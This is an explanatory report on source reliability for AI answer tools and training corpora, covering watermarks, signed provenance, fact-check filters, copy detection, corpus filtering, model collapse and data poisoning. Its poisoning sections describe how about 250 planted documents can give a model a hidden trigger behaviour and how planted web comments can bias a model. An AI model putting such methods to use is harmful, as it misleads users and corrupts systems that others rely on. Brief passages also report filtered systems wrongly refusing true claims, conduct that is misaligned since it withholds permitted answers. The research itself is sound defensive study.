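A watermark makes AI text easier to recognize if the company running the model cooperates. In a simplified version, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the possible next words into two halves. The split looks random to anyone without the key. When several words would fit equally well, the model tends to choose one from the "marked" half. Someone with the key can then count the marked words to judge whether the text carries the watermark.

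In ordinary text of *n* words, about *n* ÷ 2 fall in the marked half by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n* ÷ 2. If 540 of 900 words are marked, that is 90 more than expected. With a standard deviation of 15, this is an excess of six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. In a snippet of 25 words, the same proportion is an excess of only one standard deviation, which is very weak evidence. Watermarks therefore work poorly for tools that read only snippets.

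Anthropic now marks its models' text by default with a more elaborate method, SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the company announced this for models released after August 2, 2026, and had extended it to some older models by November. Anthropic says the mark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. In September, Anthropic's detection service was still in private preview for selected organizations, so most developers could not have used it as a filter.

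August 2 is also when enforcement of the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content begins, according to *TextSeal* (2026). TextSeal is a newer watermark whose detector looks for marked passages within a longer text. Its developers report that it is easier to detect than SynthID when the output is equally varied.

Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark, and even a better detector can't find a watermark that was never added. Such a model can also rewrite watermarked text to remove the mark for a fraction of a cent. Watermarks that survive light edits also don't reveal those edits. If someone changes 20 milligrams to 200 in a watermarked leaflet, the watermark will still correctly identify the text as mostly AI-written.

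### Signed records

A digital signature would reveal an altered figure, such as a 20 changed to 200. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records of where content came from. A publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The altered text produces a different hash, so the check fails.

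Plain text has no obvious place for such a record. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* describes keeping the record in a separate repository when a format does not support embedding, and gives text as an example. The standard now also allows embedding the record in the text itself by turning each byte into one of 256 invisible Unicode characters (Constable and Hadley, 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*). The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library, notes that the record can survive copying and pasting, but that the C2PA specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. Web pages can carry the record in their HTML, one of the three methods in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

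An answer tool would have to fetch the full signed text to use the record, because it can't check a hash of a whole page against a snippet. Anyone can also remove the record, and a filter that rejected unsigned pages would reject many legitimate ones.

The owner of the dose page can also sign it, but the signature would prove only that the owner published a maximum of 200 milligrams, not that the figure is correct. Signatures are most useful when the tool has already been set up to trust particular publishers. With a medicines regulator's public key, for example, it could recognize an unaltered copy of the official leaflet on any website.

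### Checking the claim

A filter meant to judge whether a claim is true has to compare it with evidence. *D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that programs that look for signs of manipulation can't determine whether an unaltered post is true, while programs that search for evidence depend on finding enough of it on the web.

The simplest check is to look the claim up in a list of known falsehoods. *Toward a Safer Web* (Aldahoul and Zaki, 2025) describes a system that does this with 20,950 false headlines collected from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. The system converts a new text into an embedding, finds the closest headline, and asks a language model whether the two make the same claim. It can match texts in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. But the list contains only falsehoods that a fact-checker has already investigated, so the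 system would probably find no match for the false dose.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested web search combined with a list of unreliable sources. They collected 440 false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions, translated them into eight languages, and asked models to write an article about each one. In the filtered version, Llama 3.3 70B first turned the request into a search query. The system then retrieved five documents and dropped any from sources on the list. It wrote the article only if the model judged that the remaining documents supported the claim.

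The filter reduced the rate of articles that repeated a false claim by up to 53%. It also made the system refuse to write about many of 400 true claims, although the system had been willing to write about nearly all of the 400 without the search. The filter was most accurate for claims about the United States and often did better in a region's own language than in others. Its accuracy was low throughout in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little presence on the web.

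The instructions may have caused some of the wrongful refusals. They specified the answer "factual" if the documents supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, but gave no answer for documents that did neither. The fact-checking program in *D-SECURE* has a third verdict, "not enough information", which would suit many claims in Igbo better. Khan and colleagues also did not test the source list separately from the search, so it is unclear how much the list contributed. Fact-checkers had already investigated every false claim, so there was usually a correction to find, and new false claims would be harder to check.

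### Ten sources or ten copies

Agreement among several sources is stronger evidence for a claim when the sources are independent. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 100, and a page supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent pages multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, raising them to about 590 to 1. If nine of the ten pages copy the first, they add no evidence, because they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds rise only to 3 to 100.

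Copying is common even without intent to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

Some models count such copies as confirmation. One test presented models with false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note too strictly and rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note.

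A developer can instead find groups of copied reports and give the model only one report from each group. The usual method splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates what share of all the runs appear in both texts. Metales and colleagues treated texts with an overlap of at least 0.6 as copies. This detected 92% of articles that they had edited lightly, as a newspaper might edit an agency report. When they had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, it detected none of the 600 rewrites.

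Rewriting changes the sentences but tends to leave names, dates and figures alone. The researchers therefore tried a second test. If *E*(*o*) is the set of such details and quotations in an earlier report, and *E*(*r*) the set in a later one, the novelty of the later report is

|*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| ÷ |*E*(*r*)|

An article's novelty is the share of its details that the earlier report did not contain. If an article has 20 details and only four are new, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats any article with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

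The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented names, figures and quotations, the test caught 74%. It did much worse on ordinary journalism, where it caught only 17% of pairs that drew on the same source, probably because reporters add details of their own. It also doesn't detect whether two reports with the same details agree, so it treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" alike.

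Metales and colleagues then tested the filter by inserting claims into real news articles. Without the filter, Phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims that appeared in an article and ten AI rewrites of it. When the filter passed on only one report from each group of copies, Phi4 accepted 14%, or 34% if the rewrites contained invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims that Phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, another small model, that share fell by 10 points, apparently because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims too.

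The filter made almost no difference when two sources agreed on a lie but wrote about it separately. Comparing the texts can't reveal the agreement, and a company promoting a product could easily commission two separately written articles with the same false claim.

Removing copies seems to discard little useful information. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that giving a model up to five copies or paraphrases of a document rarely made its answers significantly more accurate.

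A language model can also look for a common origin directly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model group an answer's sources by where their evidence came from, using clues such as identical figures or a credit to the same report. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two separate origins. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which borrows from the Islamic tradition of grading the people who passed on a saying, also gives no credit for agreement between texts written by the same family of AI models. This makes sense because such models may share the same mistakes.

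Requiring two origins also excludes the many true reports that begin with only one. If a regulator announces a lower maximum dose for the heart drug, every accurate article about it will trace back to that announcement. Similarly, the four-page rule in Luo and Chen's shopping experiment removed most of the genuine brands along with the fake ones.

### Money, time and who decides

Even an automatic check can cost far more than generating the page. Checking 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, according to Desai and colleagues. At those prices, one check with GPT-6.1 Sol costs more than 20 times as much as generating an article with the small Luna model. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question. Checking all 26 would cost about 70 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and nearly $10 with Pangram.

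A search company can reduce this cost by checking each page once and storing the result. This works well for old pages, but a page published an hour ago needs a new check, and new pages are the most likely to fill a data void. Claim checks are harder to prepare in advance because they depend on the question. They also require further searches, so the user waits longer for an answer.

Filters also harm small publishers. A hospital can probably get onto an allowlist without asking, but a pharmacist with a new website may not know that the list exists. Raters may never have read sites in languages such as Igbo, detectors are less reliable on text in those languages, and there may be few other pages to confirm what the sites say. A filter that treats missing evidence as a bad sign will remove many of their accurate pages.

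Someone also has to decide which sources deserve trust. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account. A drug regulator is a good authority on a drug's maximum dose, but may be a poor one on whether it approved the drug too hastily.

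The company that runs the answer tool could decide for itself which sites to exclude, or buy ratings from a firm such as NewsGuard. In either case, publishing the list and its criteria would let the owner of a wrongly excluded site appeal, but it would also show spammers which expired domains are worth buying.

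## Provenance and curation of web-scale text collections

A model can repeat false claims from a web page in its training data, even when no search returned that page. Filters on search results can't prevent this because there is no retrieved document to check. The reader also gets no link to follow. Any protection has to come from the people who assemble the corpus, the text a model learns from.

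### From Common Crawl to a training corpus

Most AI companies disclose little about their training data, so the best accounts come from open projects. One is Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI, a US research nonprofit. Its makers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from December 2024 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

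The software first extracted the text of each page from its code. Simple rules then removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A small classifier kept only English text. Most of what remained was duplicates, partly because Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same pages.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages in the snapshots | 252.6 billion |
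| After the rules and the language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies require an estimate of how similar two pages are. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain one method in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which documents FineWeb, a widely used corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. Like the copy filter that Metales and colleagues tested, it compares overlapping runs of five words. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their runs, the chance that it treats them as duplicates is

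1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 99% when it is 0.85.

Suppose a website copies a 700-word drug leaflet and mistypes the dose. The error changes five of the 696 runs, so *s* is about 0.99 and the software will almost certainly group the two pages. FineWeb keeps a random page from each group and Dolma 3 keeps the one that Common Crawl visited most recently, so either may keep the mistyped copy and discard the original.

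A reworded copy would probably be kept alongside the original. The AI rewrites in that earlier test all had an overlap below 0.6, and even at 0.6 the formula gives only a 21% chance of detection. A false claim worded in 20 different ways can therefore appear 20 times in the training data.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve a corpus. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, and models trained on the result hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining tenth of the text was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots. They ended up removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

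The last step is mixing, which determines how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should give the best results. Within each topic, they could repeat the highest-rated pages up to seven times. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

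### What quality filters measure

Few of the usual filters test whether a page is true. FineWeb, for example, drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Rules like these remove menus, price lists and keyword spam, but they don't stop AI-generated text, because language models write full sentences with correct punctuation by default.

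A more ambitious filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a smaller educational version of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues had the model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier to predict the scores of the rest. Under the scoring instructions, a page earns points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for teaching, and none of the five points depends on the page being correct. The official leaflet for the heart drug and a copy with ten times the dose should therefore get nearly the same score, although both might fail because drug doses aren't school material.

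Cost is one reason for not filtering web text for truth. By the earlier estimate, having a person check a page costs $1.40, so checking all 9.7 billion web documents in Dolma 3's pool would cost about $14 billion. By comparison, Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their largest reasoning model at $2.75 million.

Accuracy has some indirect influence on the choice of filters. Penedo and colleagues chose theirs by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their scores on standard tests, several of which require factual knowledge. The educational filter raised the score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and on a school science test from 46% to 57%. A filter that let in large numbers of false statements about school science would probably have done badly. But these tests give very little indication of whether a filter lets in false claims about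 an obscure drug or a false local rumor.

Writing style can change a web page's quality score even when the content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages would have failed the filter in their original form but passed after the rewrite. The exact figures are uncertain because the model may have changed more than the style.

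The classifiers may have picked up this weakness from the models used to train them. Human raters scored 100 of the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did on the same five-point scale. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. These classifiers also process at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words, so a false figure after that point would not affect the score.

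Ettinger and colleagues trained Dolma 3's quality classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from four collections of good explanations and conversations, three of which consist largely of text written by language models. The classifier might therefore give higher scores to fluent AI-generated pages, though the published description doesn't report a test of this.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes another method for cleaning Common Crawl. It acknowledges that the method does not verify facts and may retain misinformation. *CORTEX* (2026) is an exception because it includes factual accuracy among its measures of quality, though an automated accuracy score still depends on what the scoring model has learned.

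### False facts learned in training

Training adjusts a model until it predicts the text in its corpus well. If most pages about a drug give the wrong dose, the wrong dose is the better prediction, and the model will tend to repeat it. The harm from unfiltered text therefore depends on how often false statements outnumber true ones about the same thing.

Pages with false content seem to be rare for well-known subjects. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) searched Common Crawl pages from before 2023 for material related to exam questions in four subjects, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer.

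| Subject | Supporting documents per question | Refuting documents per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one in every subject. The researchers call this a very brief study. Textbook questions are also a favorable case, because there is little profit in publishing false answers to them. The pages contain little AI text, and Mohri and colleagues say they don't know whether more of it would be harmful.

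Their main experiment challenges filtering more directly. They trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered text was better for small models, but the unfiltered text was better for models that had at least 330 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and trained for long enough. Larger models even coped with added documents of random letters. This is probably because they can learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text, while filters remove useful material along with the junk.

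This result gives little reassurance about false content, because the researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether they got facts right. They also expect that enough false statements that look like good text would teach a model the wrong facts. They estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a version cleaned with a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. Below that scale, filtering is still worthwhile for most developers.

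A very small amount of false text in the training data may be enough to damage a medical language model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the models trained on it gave 4.8% more harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, but their scores on standard language tests did not change. Developers who chose filters by such scores, as FineWeb's developers did, would not have noticed the damage.

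In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main training mix, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or some 64,000 articles of 700 words. Generating them would cost roughly $75 at the earlier price for OpenAI's Luna model. Getting that many articles past the crawler and the filters would be much harder than writing them. It is unclear whether the effect depends on the share of false text or the number of false articles, so the result may not carry over to a corpus that large.

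Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. According to the review, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check works on a model that has already learned something false, but it needs a reliable database, and most subjects other than drugs and diseases don't have one.

### Deliberate poisoning

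Poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change how a model behaves. The attacker may want to spread a false claim, make the model worse, or give it a hidden behavior that only the attacker knows about.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that outsiders could realistically influence corpora. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, and users download the pages themselves. The lists often stay the same for years while the pages change and domains get new owners. A user may therefore train on text that the makers of the data set never saw. The researchers also found that copies of Wikipedia can preserve vandalism even if editors soon reverse it.

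A very small number of planted documents can give a language model a hidden behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant the behavior in all of them, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, and in a related test, further training on clean text weakened the effect.

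The hidden behavior was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Anthropic describes the result as applying to simple, low-stakes behaviors. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text trained the model to respond differently. False pages about the dose of a common drug would be outnumbered by thousands of accurate ones, so the result does not show that 250 pages can teach a model a false dose. A drug released last month may have only a few accurate pages, and 250 false ones might well be enough.

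In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text that outsiders plant on websites, such as in reader comments, would survive curation. They ran simulated examples through Dolma 3's filters and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry such text into the corpus. That is probably a ceiling, because it assumes that someone targets every suitable page and that no website blocks the attempt. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool, although that is a share of filtered pages rather than of all crawled pages.

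The filters removed about 95% of the pages that still contained planted text after extraction, but they also removed 93% of pages with genuine comments. So they seem to have dropped most of the pages with planted text for ordinary reasons, such as poor formatting or not being in English, without recognizing the planted text. Planting text in advertisements didn't work either, because Common Crawl usually doesn't capture their text.

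Graf and colleagues trained models with planted text that favored one well-known company over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without it. At 0.001%, the figure was still 63.7%. After the usual further training that turns a model into an assistant, the 19-point difference at the 0.1% level fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it's uncertain whether the same training would protect commercial models equally well, and a preference between companies may be easier to remove than a factual claim.

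### Models trained on the output of other models

A corpus can also deteriorate without false or planted pages. If each model is trained on the previous one's output, rare words, facts and styles gradually disappear, a process known as model collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Later models produced increasingly repetitive and nonsensical text. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the decline was minor.

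Simple sampling explains part of the loss. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare side effect of the heart drug, and a model generates 10,000 new documents, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that trains only on the new documents can't learn about the side effect, and neither can its successors.

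Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that human text doesn't vanish when models write more. They compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. In their mathematical version, a simple linear model, let *E* be the error of the first model. After *k* rounds of replacement, the error is *k* × *E*, so it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is at most

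*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

which never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*, even though the original data become a smaller and smaller share of the total. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in much the same way.

Dohmatob and colleagues are less optimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their theory, if even 1% of a corpus is synthetic text that differs from real text, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier result that errors need not grow forever, since a mixed corpus may still never be as good as a clean one.

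In real corpora, AI text seems to accumulate alongside human text rather than replace it. FineWeb and Dolma 3 both include about a hundred web snapshots, many from before ChatGPT, and even in the newest snapshots only about a quarter of pages contain AI text. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. After its main training phase, Olmo 3 went through a shorter one on 100 billion tokens, about 58% of them synthetic according to the published breakdown. About half of the synthetic text was for mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the answers.

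A general collapse therefore seems avoidable as long as developers keep the older human text. Rare subjects and small languages are more at risk because they have so little human text that a modest amount of AI text can exceed it.

### Snapshots, hashes and dates

Keeping a fixed copy of the text protects against pages that change later. If the data set's makers also publish a hash of each document, anyone can confirm that their copy is the one the makers examined, although a hash, like a signature, is no evidence that the text is accurate. At 32 bytes each, hashes for Dolma 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take up about 310 gigabytes, less than 1% of the space needed for the text. If a data set lists only web addresses, checking hashes also means losing pages with harmless changes, because any change makes the check fail.

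Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls and flagging pages on which new comments have appeared. This would catch some planted text, but it would also flag every active discussion, so developers would need a second check to decide what to remove.

Dates help a developer distinguish a false figure from an outdated one. If a regulator lowered a drug's maximum dose in June, a page from March may have been right at the time. But many corpora don't keep dates. *CORTEX* notes that Resiliparse, the program that extracted the text for Dolma 3, does not reliably recover them, so its makers ran a second program as well. The second program can't recover dates for the many pages that have none in their code.

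A crawl date is harder to fake than a date supplied by the publisher, because the archive records it. It shows that the text existed by then, but not when someone wrote it.

Crawl dates make it possible to build a corpus from before ChatGPT, which would contain almost no text from modern language models. There is plenty of raw material. The collection that Mohri and colleagues used, which ends before 2023, has 240 trillion tokens, and 3.8 trillion remain after strict filtering. Such a corpus is useful as a source of human-written text for training detectors and preventing model collapse. However, it still contains the content farms and conspiracy theories of its time, and a model trained only on it would have no information about drugs approved since. Developers could add recent text from a smaller set of sources they have checked.

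Open corpora already combine sources with different cutoff dates, though not always to improve accuracy. Dolma 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. That copy would lack any correction Wikipedia's editors made in 2024, while the web pages could still repeat the old error.

### Knowing and choosing the sources

A source-level record stores where each document came from, when the crawler fetched it, what license applies, and which filters changed it. If a site turns out to have invented its medical advice, the developer can use the record to find all its pages and remove them from the next corpus. This information is easy to save from the start but hard to reconstruct later. The record doesn't show that a source is reliable, and publishing it may also help attackers choose their targets, as Graf and colleagues point out.

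Removing a page from the corpus doesn't remove what an existing model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the page, but the full training process for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips, and commercial models cost far more. Developers are therefore more likely to correct a known error by training the model further or checking its answers.

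Licensed archives, such as those of newspapers and scientific publishers, come with an organization that can answer for the text and may supply corrections. But they are expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million. They are also small. A newspaper archive with a million articles of 700 words each has about 930 million tokens, equal to 0.016% of Olmo 3's main training mix. A license gives permission to use the text but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

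Developers can give a small source more influence by repeating it. Suppose a corpus contains one official leaflet with the correct dose and ten pages with a false one. Including the leaflet seven times improves the ratio from 1:10 to 7:10, which still favors the false dose. Also lowering the weight of the ten pages could make the correct dose dominant. But someone has to rate the sites first, and any mistake in the leaflet would also count seven times.

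Current weights reflect goals other than reliability, and Ettinger and colleagues chose theirs mainly to improve test scores. Their final mix uses each page in a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times on average but leaves out about a third of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages. Encyclopedic facts may have been of little use to the small models in their tests. A developer who cared most about accurate answers on medicines would probably choose different weights.

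Fact-checks in the training data give a model the correction along with the false claim, which seemed to help in the work by Wack and others on state propaganda. But fact-checkers can cover only a tiny fraction of what people publish, and a model trained before a correction appeared can find it only by searching.

### Wikipedia's restriction and the EU's required summary

Some protection has to come from the websites that supply the text. In March 2026, the English-language Wikipedia prohibited contributors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Contributors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to help translate articles, as long as they check the result.

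Wikipedia's restriction on AI-generated text governs how people write articles, while a separate, older policy requires reliable sources for their content. The restriction still helps accuracy, because a model can produce a plausible article with invented references much faster than volunteers can check it. The extra work falls to those volunteers, who have to recognize AI text without wrongly accusing people whose style resembles it. Wikipedia's editions in other languages make their own rules. Developers benefit only if they use a recent copy of Wikipedia, so the restriction has no effect on the 2023 text in Dolma 3.

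The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before then.

In the European Commission's template, companies name the main public data sets, give a general description of licensed and other private data, and state whether they used data from their users or synthetic text. For pages they collected themselves, they list the names of the crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

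Such a summary could show that a model was trained heavily on a large content farm or the Pravda network. A new domain with a single page about a heart drug would be far too small to be listed. The template also doesn't require companies to list individual pages or check whether the content is true, so two companies could file identical summaries even if only one had removed the false doses.
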